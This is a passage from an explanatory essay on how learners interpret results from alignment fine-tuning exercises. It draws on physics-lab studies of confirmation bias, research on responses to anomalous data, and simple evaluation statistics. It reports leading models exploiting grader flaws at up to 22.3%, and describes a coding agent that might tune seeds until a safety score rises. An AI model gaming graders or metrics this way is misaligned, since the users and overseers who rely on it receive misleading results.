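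Leading models also differ in how often they cheat. Gupta and Joshi cite tests in which 13 of them used software tools to carry out tasks graded by a script. The models exploited flaws in the grading at rates from 0% to 22.3%. When the researchers strengthened the graders, exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models succeeded at their tasks as often as before. These models differ in much more than their safety training, so the range can't show how much any one technique contributed. But it is wide enough that a learner can't tell whether a model will cheat when the grading allows it just from knowing that it is a leading model.

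A learner can be nearly certain that fine-tuning will change how a model responds to requests like those it was trained on. She should be much less sure that the change will survive more training or an untried attack, and getting DPO to work in an afternoon gives her no reason to be more confident of that.

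## What students learn from laboratory work with a guaranteed result

Physics students have repeated experiments with known results for more than a century, and researchers have measured some of what they learn. In a confirmation lab, the teacher knows the result in advance and expects students to reproduce it. A student might roll a cart down a track and check that its acceleration matches the formula from the lecture. Nobody appears to have done comparable research on alignment exercises, so any conclusion about fine-tuning is an inference from physics.

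### Do the labs teach physics?

Universities often justify these labs as a way to reinforce lectures. In *Value added or misattributed?* (2017), Holmes, Olsen and colleagues tested this in nine introductory courses at three American universities. The labs were optional, so the team could compare students who took them with students who took only the lecture course.

Comparing exam scores directly would have been unfair, because the students who signed up for labs tended to be stronger already. The team therefore split each final exam into questions that a lab had covered and questions that no lab had covered, and calculated for each student

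difference score = share of lab-related questions correct − share of other questions correct

A strong student does well on both kinds of question, so subtracting one score from the other removes most of the effect of her general ability. Suppose students who took the labs average 78% on the lab-related questions and 75% on the rest, while other students average 70% and 71%. The differences are +3 and −1 percentage points, so the labs added 4 points.

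The measured benefit, from more than 2,600 exam results, was 0.24 points, with a standard error of 0.67, which is hard to reconcile with a benefit of more than about 1.6 points. The estimate was −0.62 points, with a standard error of 1.58, on questions that students can answer by reasoning without calculation, where hands-on experience might be expected to help most. On midterm exams, the average benefit for the same kind of question was 3.3 points, but that average counted many students several times, and a test that allowed for this showed no effect.

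The manuals for these labs left space for predictions and reflection, and at one university students had to discuss their progress with a teaching assistant before they could finish. But Holmes and colleagues suspect that following instructions and handling unfamiliar equipment took up most of the students' attention. Students can complete an experiment without thinking as hard about the physics as its designer had to.

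Their method would miss a benefit spread evenly across the exam, such as a general rise in motivation. It could also miss gains in one group of students if another group did worse. Because every student also had lectures, the study shows only that the labs added nothing measurable to the rest of the course. Later researchers have mostly accepted the result. *Lessons from pendulums* (Descamps, Tobin and colleagues, 2025) concludes from the literature that traditional labs generally fail to teach concepts and also make students' views of science less like an expert's.

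### What students think experiments are for

Much of the evidence on students' views comes from a survey called E-CLASS. Students respond to 30 statements, such as "Calculating uncertainties helps me understand my results better". They score +1 for each response that matches the experts', 0 for a neutral one and −1 for the opposite, so total scores can range from −30 to 30.

In *Open-ended versus guided laboratory activities*, Wilcox and Lewandowski (2016) analysed survey responses from 4,915 students at 67 institutions, collected at the start and end of a lab course. They compared courses that used only guided activities with courses whose teachers reported at least one week of open-ended work.

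| Courses | Students | Score before | Score after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-year, guided only | 3,487 | 16.0 | 14.1 |
| First-year, some open-ended work | 592 | 15.4 | 15.5 |
| Later years, guided only | 279 | 18.1 | 17.2 |
| Later years, some open-ended work | 553 | 18.6 | 19.7 |

In the first year, scores in open-ended courses did not fall, but they rose little, if at all. Scores in guided courses fell slightly, by about two points on a 60-point scale. The difference between the two kinds of course remained after Wilcox and Lewandowski adjusted for starting scores, year, gender and whether students were majoring in physics.

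But nobody assigned the courses at random. Teachers who include open-ended work may have smaller classes or know more about education research, and either could affect the scores. Part of the gap may also come from the survey itself. The statement with the largest difference was "When doing an experiment I usually think up my own questions to investigate". An honest student whose manual supplied every question would have to disagree, whatever she believed about science.

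More recent work mostly points the same way, though some of it is weak. *Lessons from Transforming Second-Year Honors Physics Lab* (2024) reports that E-CLASS scores fell much less after teachers redesigned a course, but the fall was not statistically significant either before or after the redesign. *Gender Equity in Physics Labs* (2024), a review, cites a comparison, adjusted for starting scores, in which students of all genders scored higher after skills-focused labs than after concept-focused ones.

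Open-ended labs don't seem to work better when they're connected to current research. Markert, Verostek and colleagues (2026), in *CURE-like, not cure-all*, ran two labs in parallel in which students designed and revised their own experiments. One used ordinary teaching equipment and the other used muon detectors, which connected the work to current particle physics. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups in critical thinking or in four measures of attitude, including students' confidence in their own ability. Since neither group did a guided lab, the study can't show whether open-ended labs are better than guided ones.

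### Making the data agree

For someone about to judge alignment methods, a few points on a survey matter less than what she does with a result. Stein, Smith and Holmes (2018), in *Confirming what we know*, studied this in the lab notes of 107 groups of students at three institutions. In their first lab session, the students tested whether the time a pendulum takes to swing back and forth, its period, depends on how far it swings. They had a formula for the period:

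T = 2π√(ℓ/g)

Here ℓ is the pendulum's length and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The formula leaves out the width of the swing because it is an approximation for small swings. The true period is longer by a fraction of roughly θ²/16, where θ is the starting angle in radians, or about 0.2% at 10 degrees and 3% at 40 degrees. Students with a stopwatch and some patience can detect the difference.

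The course's teachers wanted students to improve their measurements and draw whatever conclusion the evidence supported, not to confirm a known result. They also taught a statistic for comparing two sets of measurements. Values below 1 meant the sets were indistinguishable, and values above 3 meant they differed. By the end of the session, 40 groups had measurements that contradicted the formula.

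About 30% of the groups recorded at least one questionable research practice, the researchers' term for conduct that casts doubt on the objectivity of a result. The most common was unjustified interpretation, which occurred in 21 groups. One group called its experiment inaccurate only because the statistic was high. Three groups manipulated their data by inflating the uncertainty until the disagreement disappeared. One raised its standard errors tenfold because it liked the low values this produced.

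Of the groups with questionable practices, 90% showed at some point that they were trying to confirm the formula. This figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers inferred the goal from the same notes, several of the practices they counted were already about agreement with the formula, and they counted remarks as mild as calling a mismatch a "concern". The groups' conclusions are better evidence. Groups that skewed their work towards confirmation collected much the same data as groups with no questionable practices, but were less likely to reject the formula when their data contradicted it.

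The rate also differed significantly between two semesters at the same institution, which suggests that teaching affects it. Stein and colleagues regard 30% as a minimum, since students may not write down everything they do. An exploratory study by Smith, Stein and Holmes in 2020 added surveys, interviews and video, and its results supported this suspicion. Questionable practices seemed more frequent on video than in the notes, and they occurred even though the instructors had told students that the lab had another purpose.

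The surveys and interviews help explain why the instructors' message had so little effect. Students overwhelmingly expected labs to confirm what they had learned, and nearly all their earlier labs had done so, whether tightly scripted or fairly loose. Smith and colleagues therefore suspect that the goal of confirming a result does more harm than detailed instructions do. This distinction is useful to people who write notebooks, because an exercise can leave a lot of the coding to the learner and still have only one acceptable result.

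Expectations can also form within a single session. *Let's just pretend* (Smith and Holmes, 2020) describes two enthusiastic students, Anders and Jesper, who were filmed during a scripted lab on static electricity after spending the previous semester designing their own experiments. They started by inventing small tests of their own and fell behind the rest of the class. When the others began to leave, Anders suggested that they just pretend the next experiment, in which a fluorescent bulb was supposed to light up, had worked. They said into the researchers' microphone that the bulb was glowing, though they hadn't seen it light up, and then discussed why it would.

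Two students chosen for their enthusiasm can't show how common this is. Still, both were curious and had practice designing experiments, and teaching staff graded the worksheet only for completion. They seem to have given up on the experiment because time was nearly up and they already knew what to write.

#### When the expectation helps

Expecting a known result can also make students work harder. Descamps, Jeon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamics of Productive Confirmation Framing in an Introductory Lab*, followed three students who tested Galileo's claim that the width of a pendulum's swing doesn't affect its period. The period they measured rose slightly as the swing grew wider. Two of them assumed they had made an error, so they looked for a physical cause. They asked whether friction or the way they released the weight could produce a larger error on wider swings. They plotted the data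 several ways and corrected two faulty graphs.

Someone who didn't care about the result might have done none of this. But the students could stop searching only when they had explained the difference away, and eventually one of them extended the vertical axis to run from 0 to 2 seconds, which made the rising line look flat. They decided to show both versions of the graph, which was more honest than showing only the flat one. The third student, who was taking part by video call, had said early on that the correlation was too strong to ignore, but she gradually dropped out of the discussion after a mistake with a spreadsheet.

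The researchers picked this episode because it was unusual, but it shows that troubleshooting and self-deception can both start with the belief that something must have gone wrong.

### Teachers who keep the result on course

Teachers, like students, protect the expected result. According to Allen (2008), in *‘Now This is What Should Have Happened…’*, they often tell the class what should have happened when a school practical fails. Some also rig the equipment. Allen cites Nott and Smith, who defended this in 1995 as a way to keep pupils from collecting data that would seem to refute a correct theory.

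The defence assumes that pupils know which theory is correct. In his own research, Allen found that pupils with a mistaken theory rejected valid results to protect it, and gave in only under pressure from classmates. Eight of the ten pairs he interviewed admitted letting their preconceptions govern what they recorded or concluded. One of the most common forms of misconduct he saw was throwing out a result and repeating the experiment in a different way.

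Sociologists have described lessons in which pupils "discover" a planned result as stage-managed, and have compared them to bedside teaching in medicine, where students work towards a diagnosis the hospital has already made. The teacher has to guide the class, because the lesson can go wrong at many points, but without giving away so much that the discovery is obviously staged. A designer who fixes a notebook's random seed and tests its settings in advance has done most of this staging before the learner arrives. Pupils can see a teacher adjust the apparatus, but the learner may never notice that the notebook needed any adjustment.

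Students who go on to do research can eventually no longer count on their experiments working. The sociologists Delamont and Atkinson followed doctoral students who had spent years doing experiments that worked and then found that research experiments often fail. A newcomer who moves from notebooks to a research project could have the same experience and wrongly blame herself or the method.

### From pendulums to notebooks

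Fine-tuning exercises are most like confirmation labs in having a known answer. Markert and colleagues rank lab questions by who knows the answer, from everybody in the class to nobody. ARENA's full-stop exercise is near the "everybody" end, because the study guide describes how GPT-2's text will change with and without the KL penalty. Harvard's replications with a twist are near the "nobody" end, because perhaps nobody had tried that model with those prompts.

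The research on questionable practices should carry over best to exercises with a known answer, because it concerns what people do when they think they know how the data should look. A learner who expects her safety score to rise can easily push it up. She can try another seed after a disappointing run but stop after a good one, or inspect the judge's labels only when the score is low. Either takes less effort than timing a pendulum again. Either also leaves less of a record, because rerunning a notebook cell normally replaces its old output, whereas Stein's students were told to write down everything they did.

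Marks probably make this worse, but removing them is unlikely to solve it. The pendulum students didn't have to confirm the formula, and the instructors emphasised the process over the product. Stanford sensibly lets students earn credit for carefully analysing a safety score that hasn't risen. But if students arrive expecting a good result to mean a higher safety score, fair marking may not change their minds.

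Lack of time should have similar effects in both settings. Someone at a bootcamp who wants to investigate a strange answer on Tuesday afternoon knows that the next exercises start on Wednesday, and she can see other pairs finishing. If she already knows the expected result, she can easily write it down and move on, as Anders and Jesper did.

Bootcamp participants are adults who competed for a place, so they may care more about understanding the method than students who need a physics credit. That should help, but only to a limited extent, because most of the students in Holmes's study could have skipped the labs, and Anders and Jesper were very keen. Many people who enter AI safety also studied science or engineering, so they may bring expectations they formed in those labs. The doctoral researchers who attended ARENA are a likely exception because they have seen many of their own experiments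 fail.

#### Learning the method

Holmes's finding that labs taught no measurable physics is harder to apply to alignment exercises. A student can push a cart along a track without thinking about Newton's laws, but a student in Stanford's assignment has to work through the DPO formula to write the loss herself. An automatic test can catch it if she confuses the preferred and rejected answers. She may well learn more about DPO than the physics students learned about motion.

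This argument doesn't apply to a notebook that supplies all the code. In Hugging Face's film-review exercise, the learner can run the cells in order without considering why there is a KL penalty, much like the student with the cart. A designer could use Holmes's method to measure how much she learns. The designer would test her on topics the notebook covers and on topics from the same course that it doesn't, then compare her results with those of people who only did the reading.

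Automatic tests also change what a learner can infer from a bad result. A physics student who gets the wrong period can't easily tell whether the formula or her timing is at fault. A learner whose functions pass their tests has some evidence that her code is sound, so she has less reason to dismiss a low safety score as a bug. But the tests don't cover everything, and they may strengthen the habit of looking for the expected answer. Passing them means that the code does what the designer specified, and that is a poor standard for judging an experiment, even if it is reasonable for a function.

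#### Views of research

Wilcox and Lewandowski's results suggest that the rest of a course matters as well. Their open-ended group included any course with at least one week of open-ended work. Among the more advanced courses, those with projects lasting several weeks did no better than those with shorter activities. ARENA ends with a week-long capstone and Harvard's course with a research project, so both resemble the courses in which students' views held up, at least on this measure. Someone who takes an online course and does only its prepared labs is closer to the guided-only group, and enrolments suggest that there are far more of these learners.

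The comparison doesn't show how large the effect would be. The physics students spent a whole term in the lab, while an online learner may spend two hours on RLHF. She also may not think of the notebook as research, which would make it less likely to change her view of what research is.

#### A settled law and a disputed method

The largest difference is in what the exercise confirms. Physicists understand pendulums thoroughly, so a student has good reason to trust physicists over her own stopwatch. Suppose she is 99% sure of a textbook law, and she thinks a beginner's measurements would contradict it 20% of the time if it were true and 90% of the time if it were false. By Bayes' rule, she should still be about 96% sure of the law after one contradictory result.

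Suppose a learner is 60% sure that DPO will make a certain model safer. Nobody has tried it on that model, and her test shows no improvement. If the chances of a misleading result are the same as for the pendulum, her confidence should fall to 25%. She would be making a serious mistake if she dismissed the result as readily as the physics student could, though the habit might feel the same to her.

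The dispute over these methods may also protect some learners, since a person who has read critics of RLHF has less reason to think that the score *must* rise. She may even hope that it won't, and could then be just as selective with her seeds and her judge's labels as a learner who wants it to rise. Physics labs offer little evidence about people who want an experiment to fail, since only three of the 107 groups in Stein's study set out to disprove the formula.

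Mistakes also matter more when the method is in dispute. A physics student who dismisses a correct measurement still leaves with a pendulum formula that is accurate to about 3% at 40 degrees. A learner who reruns her notebook until DPO works can't count on her conclusion being even approximately right, and she may later have to decide whether a company's safety training is good enough.

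## How learners respond to a result they did not expect

A learner who gets a disappointing score can do more than rerun the notebook. The DPO exercise with 50 harmful requests, for example, could have gone the other way, with the judge rating 30 answers safe before training and only 19 afterwards. This would be an anomalous result, one that conflicts with what the learner expected or was taught to expect. The evidence on how people react to such results comes from science students, psychology experiments and a few working scientists, not from alignment courses.

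### Eight responses to 31 unsafe answers

Chinn and Brewer (1993), in *The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition*, proposed that people respond to anomalous data in seven ways. Drawing on the history of science and research on students, they argued that scientists and schoolchildren react in the same basic ways. Chinn and Brewer (1998), in *An Empirical-Test of a Taxonomy of Responses to Anomalous Data in Science*, tested the list. The results generally supported it but revealed an eighth response, in which a person says she is unsure whether the data are valid. The table applies all eight to a learner who believes that DPO makes models safer.

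| Response | What the person does | What the learner does with her 31 unsafe answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignoring | Disregards the data without explaining them away | Starts the next exercise |
| Rejecting | Gives a reason why the data are wrong | Blames a bug, the judge or an unlucky seed |
| Professing uncertainty (added in 1998) | Says she can't tell whether the data are valid | Writes that the score may not mean anything |
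| Excluding | Says her theory was never meant to cover the data | Decides that DPO is a method for larger models |
| Holding in abeyance | Accepts the data and expects her theory to explain them one day | Notes the score as a puzzle and goes on trusting DPO |
| Reinterpreting | Accepts the data but explains them without changing her theory | Concludes that DPO worked and that mislabelled pairs taught the model the wrong thing |
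| Making a peripheral change | Accepts the data and changes a minor part of her theory | Decides that DPO makes models safer only when β is high enough |
| Changing theory | Accepts the data and gives up a central belief | Stops believing that DPO reliably makes models safer |

The original seven responses differ in whether the person accepts the data as valid, whether she can explain why she accepts or doubts them, and whether she changes her theory. In the first six rows of the table, she leaves the exercise with the same opinion of DPO she had before.

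The categories don't show how reasonable a response is. A learner who rejects the data after reading the answers and finding that the judge mislabelled ten of them is in the same category as one who just says that something must have broken. Chinn and Brewer cite a 1982 study by Pickering and Monts in which chemistry undergraduates took correct measurements that contradicted their beliefs. Of the students, 45% called the measurements wrong, and 47% of that group gave only a vague reason or none.

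Patrice Potvin, who studies science teaching in Montréal, later reviewed 86 studies of how learners respond to contradictory information. Research Outreach's *Conceptual change* (2022), a summary he approved, lists 11 responses. These include failing to notice the contradiction, being unsure how to interpret it, and keeping a theory but believing it less firmly. Potvin found the responses at similar frequencies, so theory change, which teachers usually hope for, was no more typical than the others.

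Weaker belief is an important addition to Chinn and Brewer's categories for anyone interested in calibration. A learner who goes from 80% to 60% sure that DPO will make her model safer fits none of their categories. She hasn't changed her theory, but her confidence may have dropped exactly as much as one bad run warrants.

### What makes people change their minds

In an early experiment, Chinn and Brewer (1992), in *Psychological Responses to Anomalous Data*, gave 54 undergraduates a text arguing that a meteor impact caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous period. Some read five pages of evidence, including a crater of the right size and age. Others read only about an unusual amount of the metal iridium in a layer of clay. The students then read something that contradicted the theory. In one version, a scientist had used a small laboratory model to calculate that the dust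 from an impact would have blocked all sunlight for 18 months and killed everything. Since life survived, the scientist argued, no meteor could have struck.

Students who had read more evidence for the impact theory were less likely to abandon it. Two students had good reasons for keeping it. One rejected the new data because a small rock in a laboratory can't represent the Earth. The other accepted the 18 months of darkness but pointed out that some organisms can live without light.

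Chinn and Brewer call a belief entrenched if a lot of evidence supports it and the person uses it to explain many other things. A belief can also be entrenched because the person doesn't want to give it up, as with smokers who believe smoking won't harm them. Someone who has read for months about the success of DPO will probably give up the belief that it works less easily than someone who first heard of it that morning.

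Background knowledge can help a learner dismiss an unexpected result or check it. Chinn and Brewer describe a 1979 experiment in which students read a study that contradicted their opinion on whether the death penalty deters crime, and became less sure of that opinion. They then read criticisms of the study's methods and ended up more convinced than at the start. Chinn and Brewer suspect that people who can think of such criticisms on their own would reject the study immediately. If so, a learner with years of programming experience may find it easier than a beginner to explain away 31 unsafe answers, because she knows many ways a run can go wrong. She also knows better how to check for those problems, if she chooses to.

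#### Having another theory ready

People seldom abandon a theory until they have another, preferably one with a mechanism they can believe. Chinn and Brewer retell how a class of nine- and ten-year-olds tested their belief that sweaters produce heat. The children left thermometers inside sweaters for 15 minutes, and the temperature didn't rise. They thought they hadn't waited long enough, so they left the thermometers overnight. When the temperature still didn't rise, they blamed draughts and sealed the sweaters in plastic bags. After several days they had no explanations left, and one boy wrote that he didn't know why. The teacher waited until then to suggest that the heat might come from the body, and after more experiments at least some of the children changed their minds.

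Potvin argues that contradictory data achieve little unless the learner already has what he calls a "plan B". He considers this the most important finding of his review.

A learner who gets a bad result from DPO can use the loss formula to find another approach. Suppose the model has only three possible answers to a request: a refusal, a harmful answer labeled as worse in the training data, and another harmful answer that is not in the data.

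| Answer | Before DPO | After DPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal (preferred) | 60% | 38% |
| Harmful answer in the training data (rejected) | 20% | 4% |
| Other harmful answer | 20% | 58% |

The refusal has lost about a third of its probability, but the rejected answer has lost four-fifths. The gap between them has therefore widened in the direction that DPO rewards, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.637. But harmful answers have risen from 20 to 31 out of 50. The loss has no term for the third answer, so nothing in it directly prevents this increase. Whether it happens in a real model depends on the model and the data.

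This explanation lets the learner replace "DPO makes models safer" with "DPO widens the gap between two given answers, which often but not always makes a model safer". Without it, she can only choose between her old belief and a result she can't explain.

#### Better data and more thought

The quality of the anomalous data also affects how people respond. They are less likely to reject data from a credible source or a replicated experiment, and they find unambiguous data harder to reinterpret. In one experiment that Chinn and Brewer cite, people tried to discover a hidden rule. Of those who got unambiguous evidence against their hypothesis, 91% moved to a correct or partly correct one, while most of those who got ambiguous evidence kept their wrong hypothesis. One judge's labels on 50 answers are closer to ambiguous evidence than to unambiguous evidence.

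People also take contradictory evidence more seriously if they expect to defend their opinion. Students who believed that everyone needs eight hours of sleep read an argument that people should sleep much less. Those who expected a later discussion with other students thought about the argument more carefully and found it more convincing. A learner who has to present her unexpected result to the class might also take it more seriously, though Chinn and Brewer knew of no study that had tested this with science students and anomalous data.

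They didn't want teachers simply to produce as much theory change as possible. For example, a physics student who reads about a perpetual motion machine in the newspaper should keep believing the laws of thermodynamics and doubt the newspaper.

### A beach ball and a galaxy

Phillips, Sundstrom and colleagues (2021), in *Not engaging with problems in the lab*, filmed 19 engineering students at Cornell University during a lab session designed to produce measurements that conflicted with the models being tested. In seven groups, the students threw balls into the air, measured the acceleration and compared it with two models. The first includes only gravity and predicts an acceleration of 9.8 m/s² throughout. The second adds air drag and predicts an acceleration above 9.8 on the way up and below 9.8 on the way down. A beach ball fits neither model because the surrounding air also buoys it up,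 which keeps its acceleration below 9.8 in both directions. The course hadn't yet covered buoyancy.

Four groups noticed the conflict and tried to explain it. The other three never really engaged with it, even though the session had begun with a discussion of confirmation bias.

One of these three groups worked steadily and had good data early. It measured 6.8 m/s² for the beach ball, and a student called this close enough to what she expected from drag. Another member later correctly told a visitor from a neighbouring table that their result ruled out both models. As soon as the visitor left, the group went back to asking "what do we do to like make it closer to 9.8?" They switched to a basketball, were delighted to measure 9.6, and concluded that the gravity-only model was probably the best.

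A learner could find 31 unsafe answers from a model trained with DPO and write in her notes that DPO had made the model worse. She could then easily try 50 milder requests, get a better score and report that one.

The researchers attribute the three groups' behaviour to what the students thought they were there to do. Some expected to confirm a model, as students do in labs with a guaranteed result. Others saw the lab as a series of requirements to get through. When a student in one group wondered whether they had answered one of the questions, another recalled that they had lost only a quarter of a point for a similar omission last time. This interpretation is based on three groups in a single session, and one group was silent for most of it, so it can't show how common such attitudes are.

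Working scientists can behave very differently. In *Puzzles and Peculiarities*, Trickett, Schunn and Trafton recorded two astronomers studying images of a ring-shaped galaxy and a physicist examining the output of his own computer model of a laser striking a pellet. The researchers noted each feature of the data that the scientists remarked on and counted how often the scientists came back to it.

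| | Astronomers | Physicist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of session | 53 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Features noticed | 27 | 9 |
| Share that were anomalous | 33% | 44% |
| Later mentions of each anomaly, while viewing the same image | 7.4 | 5.0 |
| Later mentions of each expected feature, while viewing the same image | 1.7 | 1.2 |

The astronomers found a region with plenty of gas but no new stars. They tried several explanations, couldn't settle on one, and agreed to "gloss over it". But they kept returning to the region, proposed four more hypotheses, and were still discussing it about 20 minutes after they first saw it. The physicist said he was finished, then interrupted himself to reconsider an oddity he had apparently explained two images earlier.

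Three astronomers can't represent all scientists, and they differed from the Cornell students in more than training. They were analysing their own data and couldn't get the answer from a manual or teaching assistant. A learner working through a prepared notebook is in the students' position, while someone doing a capstone project is closer to the astronomers'.

The scientists also proposed explanations for most of the anomalies but rarely for results they had expected. This was reasonable if their expectations were sound, but a learner who is trying to find out whether DPO works can't assume that their own expectations are.

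### A bug or a finding

A learner who blames a bug for her 31 unsafe answers will often be right, especially if the exercise is known to work. Scientists reason similarly. Chinn and Brewer quote the physicist Richard Muller, who estimated that anyone who dismisses every claim of a great new discovery will be right 95% of the time.

The philosophers Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine argued that an experiment never tests a hypothesis in isolation. The learner's run tested DPO together with her code, the training pairs, the value of β, the judge and the seed. She can infer from the bad score that at least one of them didn't behave as she expected, but she can't work out which by logic alone.

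A learner who blames a bad score on faulty data could use the same excuse for every bad score. The psychologist Michael Gorman told people in a rule-discovery task that any data contradicting their hypothesis had a 20% chance of being wrong. They often rejected the contradictory data, apparently assuming that it was among the wrong 20%. People did better in an experiment by Penner and Klahr, which Trickett and colleagues describe. When warned that some of the data might be wrong, they repeated the suspect experiments.

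The learner can do something similar, because a bug and a real failure of DPO lead to different results when she looks more closely. Most of the following checks take minutes:

1. **Read the answers.** She reads ten that the judge labelled unsafe and ten that it labelled safe. If the supposedly unsafe answers are harmless, she should suspect the judge before the training.
2. **Print some training pairs just before they enter the loss.** If the refusals are in the "rejected" column, she has found her bug.
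3. **Look at the loss before the first update.** It should be 0.693. If it isn't, she may have loaded the wrong frozen copy of the model or left dropout on.
4. **Train on ten pairs, many times over.** Working code should push the loss on those ten pairs far below 0.693. If it stays put, she should look for a fault in the code or the settings.
5. **Reverse every label and train again.** If the reversed labels produce *safer* answers than the intended ones, a swapped column or a wrong sign is the likely cause. If both runs end with about 31 unsafe answers, the direction of the preferences made little difference, and she should look at what the runs have in common, such as the format of the prompts.
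6. **Run the same code on a model and dataset for which DPO is known to work.**

The last check can change the odds a great deal. Suppose nobody has tested her set-up, so that she starts with the 64% chance of a bug calculated earlier. As before, correct code succeeds on the known exercise 95% of the time and buggy code 10%. If her code succeeds there, the chance of a bug falls to

(0.64 × 0.10) / (0.64 × 0.10 + 0.36 × 0.95) ≈ 16%

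The learner now has good reason to take the bad score seriously, assuming that a bug that spoiled her own run would usually spoil the known exercise too. Some bugs might not, such as a fault in how she prepared her new data.

She can then look for direct evidence that the method failed. If the model has learned to favour the preferred answers on pairs it never trained on, the optimisation worked. If refusals are nevertheless less probable than before training, she is seeing the pattern in the example with three answers. If the result also holds with a new seed, she has made the modest but real finding that DPO, with these data and settings, made this model less safe.

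#### Checking only the bad news

If the score had risen to 41 safe answers, she would probably have run none of these checks. But bugs can also make a method look better than it is. Her code might count an answer as safe whenever the judge's reply is blank, or a length limit might cut off each answer before the harmful part.

Suppose 100 learners test a method that has no effect. Sixty have correct code and, ignoring random variation, see no change. Twenty have a bug that adds ten safe answers to the score, and another 20 have a bug that removes ten. The errors cancel, so the class average correctly shows no effect. But if the learners whose scores fell keep looking until they find and fix their bug, while those whose scores rose hand in their work, 20 people will report that the method works and 80 will report no change. The average reported gain will be two safe answers, caused entirely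 by the bugs that nobody looked for.

A course that lets learners stop once the expected curve appears teaches them to debug, which is valuable, but also to treat a welcome result as proof that no debugging is necessary. They can avoid this bias by choosing their checks before they see the score and running the same checks whatever the score is. Any bugs they miss would then be less likely to favour the method being tested.

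### Who makes the odd result go away

Many notebooks come with solutions, so learners don't always resolve an odd result themselves. If a learner replaces her code with the official solution and the score rises, she knows that the solution works. But unless she compares the two versions, she won't know what was wrong with her code, or whether the official notebook only had a luckier random seed.

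A teaching assistant can ask her questions instead, but this doesn't always help. The assistant in the Cornell lab told the group that kept trying to get 9.8 that it had found "the weird thing" and should try to explain it, but he deliberately didn't reveal the cause. According to Phillips and colleagues, he spent about 650 seconds discussing the meaning of results with that group, more than with any other. The group still didn't engage with the conflict, while he spent only about 15 seconds on this with one of the groups that did. He may have given the first group more time because it was struggling, so these figures don't show that his help was useless.

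An AI coding agent can read the notebook, change it and run it again. If a learner tells it to fix her falling safety score, it may find the swapped columns. It may also try other seeds and learning rates until the score goes up, because she asked for a higher score. Either way she gets a working notebook, and she may not be able to tell which happened.

#### An experiment with 52 programmers

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how AI help affects what people learn from a programming task. They recruited 52 people who had used Python for at least a year but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Each had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio. A randomly chosen half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete solution on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz,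 without AI, on concepts, reading code and finding errors.

The group with AI scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27. Shen and Tamkin report this as a 17% difference, though it is closer to 15% of 27. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without. A difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.01). The AI group was not significantly faster, although everyone in it finished both tasks and four of the 26 people without AI did not.

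The gap between people with and without AI was widest on the questions about finding errors. Those without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think is why they learned more. The researchers hadn't planned this part of the analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the overall difference. But it is the most relevant to how learners handle unexpected results, because a learner who never has to find out why her code failed gets little practice at diagnosing failures.

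How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted most of the AI group into six patterns:

| Pattern | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
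| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the AI find or check for errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The people who gave their errors to the AI were the slowest and scored the lowest. But there were only four of them, and they chose to work this way, so they may have relied on it because they were already struggling.

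Other experiments have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to an assistant raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later, and it came mainly from people who asked the assistant to explain ideas. Those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they had to work alone. The paper also reports a set of trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help improved immediate performance but reduced later performance without help by about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly among people who asked for solutions rather than hints. The same contrast recurs throughout this work, although part of it may come from differences between the participants, who chose for themselves what to ask.

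These trials tested what people knew afterwards, and none measured whether a person can tell a bug from a real effect in an experiment. The tools have also changed. Shen and Tamkin's participants had to type a question and read the reply, and some spent several minutes working out what to ask. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with agents that don't require this.

The results suggest that a learner who gets 31 unsafe answers should ask an agent what could have caused them and which test would distinguish the causes, then decide for herself what the test shows. Telling the agent to raise the score is quicker, and a course would struggle to prevent that with a ban. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% still did, even though the researchers had explicitly warned participants.

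## How much of a small safety evaluation is noise

A learner who has fixed every bug can still get a misleading score, because the score also depends on the random seed and the choice of prompts. Evaluation noise is variation in scores that doesn't come from a real difference between models or methods. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats evaluations as experiments and adapts the formulas other sciences use to analyse experiments.

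In an invented example, a model gives safe answers to 82 of 100 harmful requests before training and 90 after. A test of 100 requests is realistic. *SimpleSafetyTests* (Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues, 2023), which Stanford's supplement uses, has 100 prompts, 20 in each of five areas such as physical harm and fraud. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that common safety datasets contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and that some researchers use only 40 or 50 of them.

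### Eighty-two safe answers, then ninety

Miller starts by imagining that the test prompts are a random sample from a vast collection of similar ones. The learner wants to know how often the model would answer safely across the whole collection, and her 100 prompts give her an estimate. Another 100 would include a few more or a few less of the requests that this model handles badly. The standard error measures how far such estimates typically fall from the true rate:

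SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the share of safe answers and n is the number of prompts. For 82 out of 100, the standard error is √(0.82 × 0.18/100), or 3.84 percentage points. For 90 out of 100 it is 3.00 points. If the two scores came from separate sets of prompts, the standard error of the difference would be

√(3.84² + 3.00²) ≈ 4.9 points

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, so here it runs from about −2 to +18 points. If the learner repeated the comparison many times with new prompts, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gain. Her result is therefore compatible both with training that did nothing and with training that removed nearly all of the unsafe answers. Eight points is still her best estimate, and a gain is much more likely than a loss.

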